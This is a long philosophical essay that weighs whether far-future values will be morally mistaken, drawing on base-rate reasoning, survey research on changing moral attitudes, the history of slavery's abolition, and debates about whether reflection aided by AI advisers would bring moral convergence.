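Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that all the main interpretations of probability have their own version of the reference class problem, including the subjectivist one, which treats probabilities as credences rather than frequencies. A forecaster who reports a personal credence in misalignment still has to decide which past cases resemble the one she cares about.

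She also has to decide how long a trial lasts. In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, a commenter points out that Laplace's rule gives very different results if a trial is a day, a year or thirty years. If we counted moral history in days, the rule would make us as confident that tomorrow's society will contain a grave wrong as it does that the sun will rise. That confidence is reasonable for tomorrow, but we can't extend it to the year 12,000 by treating each day as a separate trial.

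The classes most like the far future have the fewest members. There have been hundreds of agricultural states, but they had little in common with a civilisation spread across many planets. Rich democracies are somewhat closer, but there are only a few dozen, all recent. There have been no civilisations with large populations of digital minds, so *n* is 0 and the rule returns its starting value. The far future is an individual case, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can't solve the problem for such cases, though they can reduce it when someone makes many predictions at once.

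Societies also copy each other, which further reduces the number of independent trials. European empires learned slavery and conquest partly from each other and from Rome, so ten of them count as fewer than ten trials. If a hundred societies amount to only five independent traditions, the rule gives 6/7, or 86%, instead of 99%. But we shouldn't reduce the number to one, because the Aztecs also kept slaves and killed captives, and they had no contact with Europe, Africa or Asia until the sixteenth century.

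Societies that haven't copied each other can also make similar mistakes because they have something in common. A forum post that shares Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, traces most past atrocities to a moral circle that was too small. If people tend to ignore the suffering of outsiders, that tendency would help explain why *p* is high, and it is what we want to learn from the record. A history of ignoring outsiders is also better evidence that people will neglect digital minds than that they will choose the wrong discount rate.

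### Judging the past by present standards

We decided that all those societies erred. If we judge them by present values, they count as wrong wherever they disagreed with us, so the finding that they all erred shows only that values change. A Roman using Roman values could judge our society just as harshly, for example for neglecting the gods.

A moral realist can answer that our standards are closer to the truth than Roman ones. But the argument concludes that our own standards are probably defective too. This undermines the evidence for the argument less than it might seem to, because the argument relies only on the moral judgments we are surest of. We can be sure that slavery was wrong while suspecting that some other belief of ours is false, just as an author can stand by every sentence in her book and still expect it to contain a mistake somewhere.

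Judging the past by present standards can also make it look better than it was, because the errors we notice most easily are the ones somebody has since corrected. If killing animals for food is gravely wrong, nearly every society on record has made that mistake, but most people today would leave it off a list of past moral errors because they make it too.

Anti-realists need a different version of the argument, since Williams addresses his to people who believe in moral truth. An anti-realist who uses her own idealised values as the benchmark can still observe that nearly all past societies were far from anything she would endorse after reflection, and infer that future ones probably will be too. If she instead judges each society by what its own members would have valued after reflection, she has much less to go on, since nobody knows, for example, whether a thoughtful Roman with unlimited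 time and information would have given up slavery.

### The forecaster of 1700

The 70% essay uses slavery to show how badly an inductive argument can fail when the world changes. A forecaster in 1700 who found slavery in all of a hundred societies and applied the rule would have given a 99% chance that the next society would keep slaves. Almost nobody had ever argued against slavery. The essay names Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, as its first recorded opponent, after several thousand years of civilisation. Yet within three centuries of 1700, almost every country had outlawed slavery.

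One reply is that he picked the wrong thing to predict. If he had forecast that later societies would do *something* gravely wrong, he would have been right, as colonial massacres, the Holocaust and racial segregation show. The inductive argument about far-future values makes this broader prediction, so the end of slavery doesn't refute it.

One weakness of the reply is that a prediction that some grave wrong will occur is so easy to fulfil that we shouldn't be very impressed when it comes true. The prediction also leaves open which wrong to expect and how bad it will be. And the end of slavery shows that an error can be universal, ancient and almost unchallenged, and still be fixable, so the remaining errors might be fixed too.

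The essay illustrates this with 100,000 red balls, one of which turns blue each year. After 1,000 years, 99% of the balls are still red, but anyone who has noticed the pattern will expect them all to be blue eventually. To extend the example, suppose someone records each year whether any balls are red. After 1,000 yeses in 1,000 years, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the answer will be yes next year. Because the rule ignores order, it gives the same probability for a year 100,000 years later, when the answer will certainly be no. "Every society so far has made a grave error" is the same kind of record, since it would be equally true whether a society had made fifty grave errors or one.

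New technology keeps making new kinds of moral error possible. Factory farming hardly existed before the twentieth century, and nobody could mistreat a digital mind before there were computers. A civilisation will run out of grave errors only if it corrects old ones faster than new technology creates opportunities for more, and we can't estimate either rate from a simple count of the societies that committed such errors.

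### A future unlike the past

The 70% essay discounts the record of past moral error mainly because the far future will be too different. The technological gap between us and a successful civilisation in the year 100,000 is far wider than the gap between us and hunter-gatherers. If every human you have met is between four and seven feet tall, you can expect the next one to be as well, but you can't conclude that all living things are.

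Laplace considered the same difficulty using coins. If a coin keeps landing heads, we suspect that something about the coin favours heads, and we expect more of them. But Laplace says that if someone changes the coin before every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future". So before we use past moral errors to predict far-future values, we have to ask whether the causes of those errors would still be present in a far-future civilisation.

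There is some reason to think the past rate of moral error would carry over to the far future. Past societies differed enormously in government, religion, wealth and technology, but they all did terrible things. This suggests that the causes lie in something they shared, such as limited sympathy for outsiders or a habit of trusting custom. Those causes could last as long as people like us are in charge, but they might not if most decision-makers are artificial or if people learn to alter their own motives. A reader of the forum post on Williams suggested a more modest difference between past and present. People today have far more information than slaveholders or Vikings did, so they may be less likely to be mistaken about who can suffer.

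If the future differs too much from the past for the record of moral error to apply, we are back to whatever we would have believed without that record. The difference itself isn't evidence that future values will be right. Williams thinks rapid change should make us *less* confident in our values, since a society with new powers faces new moral questions. The 70% essay observes that most possible values are wrong, so the starting probability that future values will be right might well be below 50%.

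To estimate how much weight the record of past moral error still has, suppose the chance of grave error is 95% if the old causes are still at work and 50% if they aren't. If there is an even chance that the old causes persist, the overall chance of grave error is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 73%. A 20% chance that they persist gives 59%, and an 80% chance gives 86%. The 50% chance of grave error without the old causes is arbitrary, and changing it affects the result. With an even chance that the old causes persist, replacing it with 30% gives about 63%, and replacing it with 90% gives about 93%. On most of these assumptions, the record justifies thinking grave error more likely than not, but falls well short of justifying 99%.

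These are also probabilities of a grave wrong of Williams's kind, not of losing half of the best feasible value. A million victims a year is roughly one person in 300 in today's United States, but one in a million in a civilisation of a trillion people, which could still be wonderful. We can't infer from the record of guilty societies what share of its potential value each one lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill do suggest that a single moral error, our treatment of farmed animals, may have caused enough suffering to outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries, though that depends on how much an animal's suffering counts beside a person's.

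## How values have changed and whether the trends can be projected

The 70% essay uses the example of 100,000 red balls, one of which turns blue each year, to show how a trend can overturn a base rate. But it also points out that people have travelled faster and faster for centuries, and nobody should conclude from this that they will one day travel faster than light. We can project the number of blue balls because we know that one ball turns blue each year and none turns back, and we can set a limit on speed because we understand some physics. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about values, so a forecaster has to start from what people have measured.

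### What surveys have found

Since 1981, researchers on the World Values Survey have asked representative samples of people around the world about sex, religion, family and authority. In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues combined its results with those of two similar projects to estimate how opinion had changed on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They measured changes in odds, meaning the number of people who hold an opinion divided by the number who don't. In an average decade, the odds of accepting homosexuality nearly doubled, which would raise acceptance from 30% to about 45% in a country that started at that level.

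The table converts some of their estimates into percentages, by working out where support would stand after ten years if it began at 50%.

| Opinion | Societies with data | Support after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 92 | 65% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 45 | 63% |
| Divorce can be justified | 93 | 59% |
| Abortion can be justified | 93 | 56% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 25 | 44% |
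| Adultery can be justified | 37 | 44% |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | 42 | 41% |

People have become more permissive about many things, but not about everything. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a study of 25,422 people in 90 societies, reports that people were more tolerant of everyday behaviour overall than twenty years earlier, but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate kinds.

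The trends are fairly steady. On the 25 issues with enough data to compare two periods, changes in the earlier period correlated at 0.66 with those in the later one (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Different groups of societies also tended to move in the same directions.

Yet countries' values have moved further apart. Between 1981 and 2022, national averages spread out on 27 of 40 values in the World Values Survey, based on answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified. When Australians first took part, 39% of them and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest answers, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Most of the widening came from rich Western countries, which became much more tolerant while average attitudes in Asia and Africa barely moved.

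Countries can move in the same direction while the gap between them grows, because some move faster than others. Suppose acceptance of some practice starts at 20% in one country, where the odds multiply by 2.2 each decade, and at 10% in another, where they multiply by 1.5. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 50 after forty years, but shrinks to about 6 after 120. So we can't tell from forty years of data whether slower countries are following faster ones or will stay permanently different.

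Hong Kong seems to be following the same path as Canada, but more slowly. Between 2000 and about 2020, its average score for whether homosexuality can be justified rose from 0.29 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Canada's rose from 0.49 to 0.74. The answers about obedience in Australia and Pakistan are harder to explain as the same change at different speeds, because they moved in opposite directions.

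Trends can also reverse. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed bias tests that American volunteers had taken online. Some of the tests ask people which group they prefer, and others measure implicit bias by timing how quickly people pair each group with good or bad words. From 2007 to 2020, implicit bias fell by 64% against gay people and by 25% against Black people. Forecasts from the first nine years of data had correctly predicted the next five, and newer forecasts showed bias continuing to fall.

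Instead, all seven kinds of bias in the study rose between 2021 and 2024. On the direct questions, bias about sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone grew by between 10% and 108%. The larger percentages may exaggerate the change, because some of these attitudes started close to neutral. Younger people, whose bias had previously fallen the most, had larger increases than older people.

The 2.5 million people who took the tests in those four years were volunteers. The researchers adjusted for changes in their age, race, politics and other characteristics, but the kind of person who visits such a website could have changed in other ways. Even so, fourteen years of falling bias and one successful prediction were not enough to forecast the next four years correctly, which is a reason for caution about longer forecasts.

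### Why some opinions gain ground

We could trust a trend more if we knew what caused it. Strimling and colleagues propose an explanation, which they call moral argument theory. They think arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, whereas arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal only to people they call moral conservatives. Opinions that people can defend with the first kind of argument should therefore tend to spread.

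Suppose there are 1,000 moral liberals and 1,000 moral conservatives, and half of each group supports gay marriage. Everyone hears an argument from a randomly chosen person. Conservatives who hear an argument against their own view have a 20% chance of changing their minds, whether they support gay marriage or oppose it. Liberals who oppose it also have a 20% chance of being persuaded by an argument for it, but liberals who support it have only a 10% chance of being persuaded by an argument against it, because those arguments mostly concern purity and authority.

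Of the 500 liberals who oppose gay marriage, 250 hear an argument in favour and 50 of those change sides. Of the 500 who support it, 250 hear an argument against and 25 change sides. Support among liberals rises to 525. Among conservatives, 50 people switch each way, so support among them stays the same. In the next round there are more supporters to argue with, so conservatives begin to shift towards support too. If the arguments stay the same and people keep talking, opinion stops shifting only when everyone agrees.

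To test the theory, the researchers asked 965 Americans and Greeks which arguments could support each side of the 33 issues. Opinions with a bigger advantage on harm, fairness and liberty did tend to gain more support. The correlation was 0.63, so the advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in how opinions moved. The fit is better in the United States, where *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* gives a correlation of 0.79 across 35 policies.

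The same group had earlier tested the idea on 44 years of American polling. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* presents that work as explaining why opinion shifted fast on gay rights and hardly at all on abortion. The later ratings fit this explanation, since accepting homosexuality had an advantage of 0.57 and accepting abortion only 0.20.

The theory fails on immigration. The moral arguments it expects to prevail support giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but public support for doing so fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration created practical worries that moral arguments don't capture. The fall was small enough to be chance in their main analysis of 14 societies, but it was clear when they used all 25 with data. The theory fails on other issues too. For example, the view that parents can be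 justified in beating their children gained ground, although arguments about harm, fairness and liberty count against it. The failure on immigration matters more than a miss on one of 33 issues normally would, because immigration comes closest to testing whether people will extend their concern to outsiders, and none of the 33 issues is about animals.

Strimling also told Nautilus, a science magazine, that the process works only if people discuss an issue. So it may not yet apply to issues such as shrimp welfare, which most people have never argued about.

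Even where the theory succeeds, we can't project its trends very far. If 30% of people accept homosexuality now and the odds keep rising at the average rate, acceptance will pass 99% within a century. If 50% support equal rights for immigrants and the odds keep falling as they have, support will drop to about 8% after a century and to less than one person in 100,000 after five centuries. Over 10,000 years, any steady trend in the odds, however slow, leads to near-unanimity, and which view prevails depends entirely on which way opinion happened to be moving during the few decades of data. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) projects only to 2030, which is more sensible.

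### Whether people change or generations do

A society's opinions can shift because people change their minds or because younger people with different views replace older people who die. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to find out which by looking at 183 questions that American researchers had asked the same people three times, about two years apart.

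Suppose a woman opposes legal marijuana in her first interview and supports it in her second. If she has changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she was only wavering, both should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40% of the questions and only weak evidence on most of the others. Gay rights was one of the exceptions.

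Vaisey and Kiley (2021) then tried a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed 536 sets of answers from three separate groups of interviewees. Settled attitudes were the better explanation for 71% of the sets and lasting change for 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Vaisey and Kiley concluded that most of these attitudes form before adulthood.

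Four years is a short time in which to detect a change of mind. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, points out that studies that follow people for longer have found changes after major life transitions. According to Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, the methods used in earlier studies, including Vaisey's own, also couldn't distinguish many people changing slightly from a few people changing a lot.

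Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, argue that opinion has moved too fast for generational differences to explain. Rough arithmetic supports them on gay rights. If people spend about 60 years as adults, newcomers replace roughly one adult in 60 each year. If 80% of the newcomers accept homosexuality and only 30% of the people they replace did, acceptance rises by about 8 percentage points per decade. At the average rate Strimling and colleagues measured, acceptance starting at 40% would rise by 16 points in a decade. Even with a generation gap this large, about half the change would have to come from people changing their minds.

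Trends that depend on one generation replacing another are easier to forecast over decades, because most of the people who will be middle-aged in 2050 are already adults and their attitudes today are a reasonable guide. This doesn't work over millennia, and such trends also depend heavily on what happens while people are young. *Generational Imprints* (Keskintürk, 2025) found that after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, white Americans' attitudes to the police changed more among the young than the old. The recent rise in bias among young Americans suggests that a generation can just as easily move the other way. If people start to live for several centuries, moral changes that rely on generational replacement, including good ones, will slow down.

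### Longer records

For periods before opinion surveys, researchers have counted words in books. Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, used 15 million books in six languages, published between 1800 and 2000. He took the share of words about care and fairness, such as "justice", and subtracted the share about loyalty and authority. He expected this difference to rise if people had been widening their moral concern. In all six languages, it was much lower in the 1990s than in the first decade of the nineteenth century.

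In English, French and Italian, it did rise in the later twentieth century. Jetter suggests that this is why writers alive today feel so sure that moral concern is expanding. A World Economic Forum (2019) article describes a similar turn, in which the prominence of harm-based morality fell from 1900 to the 1970s and rose steeply from about 1980. A projection based only on books since 1950 would therefore point in the opposite direction from one based on two centuries of books.

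However, word counts are a weak guide to values. Moral language could become a smaller share of all words simply because people publish more technical books. People may also write less about a right once they take it for granted. So although Jetter's results are a good reason to doubt that concern for everyone rose smoothly over two centuries, they are weak evidence that people in 1800 cared more about strangers than we do.

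Other researchers have looked for attitudes that survived for centuries. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied German towns whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. Nearly 600 years later, people in those towns were more likely than people elsewhere to attack Jews and to vote for the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. If hatred can last that long in one place, a future society might keep its prejudices for a very long time.

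The economist Morgan Kelly criticised studies of this kind in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring towns resemble each other in many ways, such as religion, dialect and wealth. Suppose 50 towns in one region had medieval pogroms and high Nazi votes, while 50 towns in another had neither. Those 100 towns may provide closer to two independent pieces of evidence than 100, because any difference between the regions could explain the pattern. When Kelly generated random data in which nearby places had similar numbers, unrelated patterns often seemed to predict each other. So we should be less confident in persistence results than the reported statistics imply, though the criticism doesn't prove that any particular result is wrong.

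Even if the German result is sound, it shows only that the ranking of towns persisted. One town can remain more antisemitic than its neighbour for six centuries while antisemitism rises and falls in both. A forecaster of far-future values needs to know the overall level of such attitudes, which can't be inferred from the ranking.

### Has the moral circle grown?

The philosopher Peter Singer described an expanding circle of moral concern in 1981, and many writers have since treated the expansion as a fact. They usually cite the end of slavery, votes for women, decolonisation and civil rights. Jetter objects that these are anecdotes, and that the twentieth century also produced the Holocaust and two world wars. Survey results are also mixed. People have become far more accepting of gay people but apparently less willing to give immigrants equal rights.

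Still, the legal changes are hard to dismiss. Danaher notes that most societies once regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men. Hardly any government would now defend that view in public. The law recognises the basic rights of a much wider range of people than it did in 1800, even if governments often violate those rights.

Animals are a difficult case for judging whether the moral circle has grown. Danaher counts the change in attitudes to wanton cruelty among the large moral shifts of the past, and the 70% essay says that concern for animals has grown rapidly. Yet people now confine billions of animals in factory farms, a system that barely existed a century ago. The moral circle has grown to include some animals if we measure it by what people say they care about, but factory farming is a huge step backwards in how people treat them.

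A defender of the expanding circle could say that indifference to farm animals is ancient and only the technology is new. That seems right about people's values, but it doesn't support the more important prediction that fewer and fewer beings will suffer from neglect. In the ball example, suppose that ten new red balls arrive for every one that turns blue. The number of blue balls still rises every year, but their share never reaches 10%. Moral concern could likewise keep spreading while neglect grows, especially if digital minds arrive quickly.

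There are also reasons to doubt that the expansion will continue in the same way. Most groups that have entered the circle helped force their way in. Enslaved people rebelled, women marched, and colonised peoples fought for independence. The 70% essay observes that this history fits a narrower trend, in which people become more accommodating of *human* interests. That trend would give us no more reason to expect concern for animals than for cars.

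Unlike pigs, digital minds could perhaps campaign for themselves. According to the essay, people will probably take AIs' interests more seriously as AIs become more like agents, but training could teach AIs not to express their suffering. Others can campaign for those who can't, as people have done for young children and dogs. So far, such campaigns have had much less success where protection would be expensive, which is why many people who are horrified by dogfighting eat factory-farmed pork.

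Stefan Schubert, whom the essay cites, argues that many of the attitudes that keep us from a very good future don't come from a narrow moral circle. People already include other humans in their circle, yet many oppose using technology to enhance human abilities, and most see no strong reason to create more happy humans. If they came to care about digital minds in the same way, they would presumably treat existing ones well but feel no need to make more.

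Moral circle expansion could prevent a future full of neglected digital minds, but it wouldn't prevent one in which the galaxies stay empty. Whether empty galaxies would be a moral disaster is a question in population ethics, and expanding the circle doesn't make it easier to answer. Wider concern can even do harm if it takes the wrong form. For example, the people who care most about wild animals often put preserving ecosystems first, however much the animals in them suffer.

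We judge moral changes by the values they led to. Many past societies believed they had duties to their ancestors, to gods and to sacred places. Secular societies have mostly dropped these duties, but we describe this as correcting a mistake rather than shrinking the circle of moral concern. An opponent of abortion might say that the circle has shrunk by excluding fetuses. Because our values came out of the changes we are judging, we should expect those changes to look like progress.

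In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the usual social-science explanation, that greater wealth changes values in predictable ways, fits the evidence much better than the idea that the world is slowly learning moral truth. He adds that values have changed without converging. The World Values Survey supports his claim that values have not converged, at least since 1981. It gives less support to a simple link between wealth and values, because richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa.

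A moral realist could reply that wealth helps people learn moral truths by giving them education and the time to think about strangers. That is possible, but the survey results would be much the same if wealth merely made people more permissive. And if wealth is the cause, the trend might reverse in a civilisation that became poor again, whatever the moral truth is.

### Whether abolition had to happen

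People who expect moral progress to continue often have the abolition of slavery in mind. If any sufficiently advanced society would have abolished slavery, we can expect later societies to correct other moral errors as they develop. But if abolition depended on luck, a society like ours could have kept slaves, and our descendants might keep a comparable practice.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain turned against slavery when it stopped being useful to British capitalism. If he was right, other industrial economies should have been under similar pressure. In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher replied that the British slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807, so Britain acted against its own economic interest.

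Drawing on the work of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that changes in values are contingent. The campaign that ended slavery in the British Empire grew out of the efforts of a small number of people, many of them Quakers, and he thinks it could easily never have happened.

Some of the history supports him. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it for good until 1848. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in camps and factories. Evidently, industrialisation doesn't make forced labour impossible, or even unattractive to a government that doesn't object to it.

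But abolition didn't depend entirely on British campaigners. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt in 1791 and won their own freedom. The idea wasn't new, either. Danaher cites a passage in Aristotle as evidence that some people already questioned slavery in ancient Greece. An idea that keeps coming back may eventually succeed when conditions are right. But this one failed for about two thousand years, so good arguments weren't enough by themselves.

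We can't use the number of countries that later abolished slavery to settle how likely a society like eighteenth-century Britain is to abolish it, because many of those countries acted under British pressure or followed other countries' example. Nearly all of these abolitions may belong to one chain of events. That leaves very few independent cases, so it would be rash to put the probability near 0 or 1.

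People also have many more opportunities to change moral views over the far future. Suppose a campaign like the one against slavery has a 10% chance of succeeding in any century. Over 5,000 years, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. A moral change can therefore depend on luck in any one century and still be almost certain to happen eventually, as long as no lock-in ends the attempts.

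A moral correction also has to last. If it has a 10% chance per century of being made and, once made, a 10% chance per century of being undone, then in the long run it will be in force half the time. If the far future needs five independent corrections on the scale of abolition, all five would be in force together about 3% of the time. With a 1% chance of reversal per century, the figure would be about 62%. We don't know which reversal rate is more realistic, because most countries banned slavery less than two centuries ago.

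## Whether reflection and bargaining would correct moral error

People questioned slavery for about two thousand years before anyone managed to abolish it. Future people may notice their moral mistakes sooner, because they may have AI advisers that reason far better than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes, compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy at all. Advisers without our limits might find errors in our values that people could then correct. If that is likely, the probability that far-future values will be misaligned is low, however bad the past was.

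For advisers to correct moral error, they have to find the right view, and the people in power have to ask for it, believe it and act on it. Even if each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. People who fail could try again a century later unless an early lock-in prevents it, so eventual success is more likely than success at the first attempt.

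Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, call the successful outcome "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". In this outcome, most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. They must want to do whatever is best, and be willing to change course if they learn that something else is better. Philosophers call this promoting the good *de dicto*. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on even if she learned that something else was better, lacks this motivation. It matters because people are unlikely to hit a narrow target without aiming at it.

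If such convergence were nearly certain, it would hardly matter who was in charge, because even a dictator would discover and adopt the right values. Forethought found that a surprising number of the essay's draft readers believed this.

### Finding the answer and using it

There are good reasons to expect the advisers to make progress. Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society, and better evidence could settle their disagreement. Other disagreements come from slips in reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out. Forethought expects each person to be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each with a different starting point and lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

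The 70% essay responds to people who doubt that a machine could have any moral insight. It argues that an AI could reproduce human moral intuitions, just as calculators get sums right whatever numbers ultimately are. But we can check a calculator's sums, and an AI adviser that merely reproduced our intuitions would reproduce our mistakes. One trained on the books and conversations of 1700 might have produced excellent defences of slavery. To do better, it would have had to work out which intuitions to reject, and its users would have had no independent way to tell whether it had rejected the right ones.

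Even if the advisers find the right view, people may not want to hear it. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are mistaken. Future people might likewise ask only for the best version of environmentalism, or of their own religion. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, the buyer might conclude that a partner's happiness matters no more than a stranger's, and that the money should go elsewhere. I doubt that many people who suspected they would reach this conclusion would cancel the present.

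Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good senseless, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their ideally reflective self as an unpleasant alien. They don't cite a survey for this. Attitudes could also change once AI advisers have a long record of being right about other things.

The advice may also be hard to believe. The 70% essay imagines AIs telling people to care more about tiny worms in the soil than about humans, or to turn the world into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most welfare. It guesses that people would ignore them, and gives only one-in-five odds that people would follow the AIs' recommendations and optimise for value. The AIs could explain their reasons, but an argument that would persuade people after a million years of thought may not persuade them within a few days. Forethought compares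 this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

People who believe the advice still have to act on it. Plenty of people think they ought to give more to charity but don't. Wealth could help, because people tend to run out of things to buy for themselves before they run out of strangers to help. Suppose an extra pound spent on yourself is worth 1/*x* to you, where *x* is what you already spend on yourself each year, and an extra pound for strangers is always worth one ten-millionth. You will spend the first £10 million a year on yourself and give away the rest. With the same values, you would give nothing on an income of £50,000 a year and 99% on £1 billion.

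Today's billionaires don't behave like this. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. This share may understate their generosity, since they reinvest most of their income, and philanthropy could be 20–50% of what they spend. But selfish desires can also be hard to satisfy. People might collect galaxies, or want a bigger galactic art installation than their rival's. As people get richer, more of their spending goes to the desires that are hardest to satisfy, and those need not be altruistic.

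Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously the idea that the future could go well without anyone aiming at the good, but they wouldn't rely on it. Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed us out of self-interest, and humanity has become much richer although very few people were aiming for that. If having a good experience shows people that it is good, those who pursue their own happiness might all end up seeking the best experiences. However, self-interest gives people little reason to create happy strangers, and it can give them a reason to create servants who suffer.

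### Ten metres and a hundred miles

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought points out that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement therefore doesn't show that a little more reflection would bring humanity to moral agreement. For example, someone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what you want both want to cure malaria. With advanced technology, the first might build minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might consider those minds' lives nearly worthless.

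Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church regarded polygamy as a religious practice until the American government pushed hard to end it. In 1890 the Church's president had a revelation forbidding it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. If two people start at the same spot and each walks ten metres in any direction, they will still be close together, but if they keep going for a hundred miles, they can end up very far apart. Even if their directions differ by only one degree, they will be about 1.7 miles apart, and if they choose directions at random, the average gap is about 127 miles. On this picture, humanity has done so little moral reflection that we have walked only the first ten metres.

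A footnote describes a version in which the walkers keep changing direction at random. The expected gap between them still keeps growing, but more slowly, with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart.

Both versions assume that the walkers have no destination. Suppose instead that each of them covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the same village every day. If they start 100 miles apart, they will be within about five metres of each other after a hundred days. So the image is a good reason not to treat present agreement as evidence of future agreement, but it doesn't show whether reflection drives people apart, which depends on whether something draws them to the same place.

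### Whether history shows a pull

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that societies all over the world have become more liberal because liberal values are correct. By liberalism he means accepting that people are moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites the end of slavery and similar reforms, the spread of democracy, and a fall in violence. In Europe, the yearly murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today.

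Huemer argues that the usual rival explanations fail. The change was too quick for genetic evolution, since racists didn't stop having children in the 1960s. Separate economic causes might explain each reform, but it would be a strange coincidence if they all favoured the equal dignity of persons. He compares ethics to science, where ancient peoples disagreed about how the Earth formed but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree.

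He also suggests how the truth could spread. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased and more far-sighted than their neighbours. They are often writers, professors or politicians, so they have more influence than most, and the next generation of reformers starts where they left off. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's kind of tolerance, they could more easily see that atheists deserved it too. This mechanism is more realistic than a sudden conversion by AI because it doesn't require any individual to be very wise.

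But the trend is less uniform than Huemer believes. Recent surveys found falling support for equal rights for legal immigrants, though he finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved against the trend. He uses adultery as an example of old prejudices softening. Attitudes have softened since the laws that punished it with death, but people in the same surveys became less willing to say that adultery could be justified. Influential reformers also don't always move society towards the truth. In the early twentieth century, many professors and writers campaigned for eugenics.

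Philosophers also dispute his explanation. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record fits anti-realism better than realism. Nathan Cofnas credits self-interest instead, though Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks that account has a gap. Forethought lists other possibilities: the liberal trend may be a single connected trend that would have gone differently if China had industrialised first, liberal values may suit industrial economies, or countries may conform to one another to make trade easier and war less likely. We couldn't count on any of these causes to produce further moral progress in a world where human labour had no economic value.

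Even if Huemer is entirely right, the values he describes are very broad. He says nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in his sense, yet ethicists still disagree about animals, digital minds and whether to fill the galaxies with happy people. A tendency strong enough to end slavery everywhere might be too weak to settle those questions. Huemer claims only that we have a mechanism that reliably improves our practices, not that it has settled them.

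### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Forethought considers convergence more likely if moral realism is true, because everyone would then have the same truth to discover. But if that truth doesn't depend on human attitudes, it could be very far from anything humans want. Some philosophers, called internalists, think you can't sincerely believe an act is wrong without being somewhat motivated to avoid it. If they are right, people who dislike where an argument is going have a reason to stop listening, much as they avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. If externalists are right that you can accept a moral truth without being at all motivated to act on it, everyone might learn the truth without changing how they act.

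If anti-realism is true and the benchmark is your own idealised values, those values are more likely to motivate you than a moral truth alien to you would be. But other people's idealised values may differ from yours.

Forethought argues that people would probably still disagree after reflection, because facts and logic leave too many ethical questions open. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, they would have to agree on what happiness is and on which possible experiences, most of which nobody has ever had, contain the most of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If two people face 30 such questions and have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they have about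 a 4% chance of agreeing on all of them.

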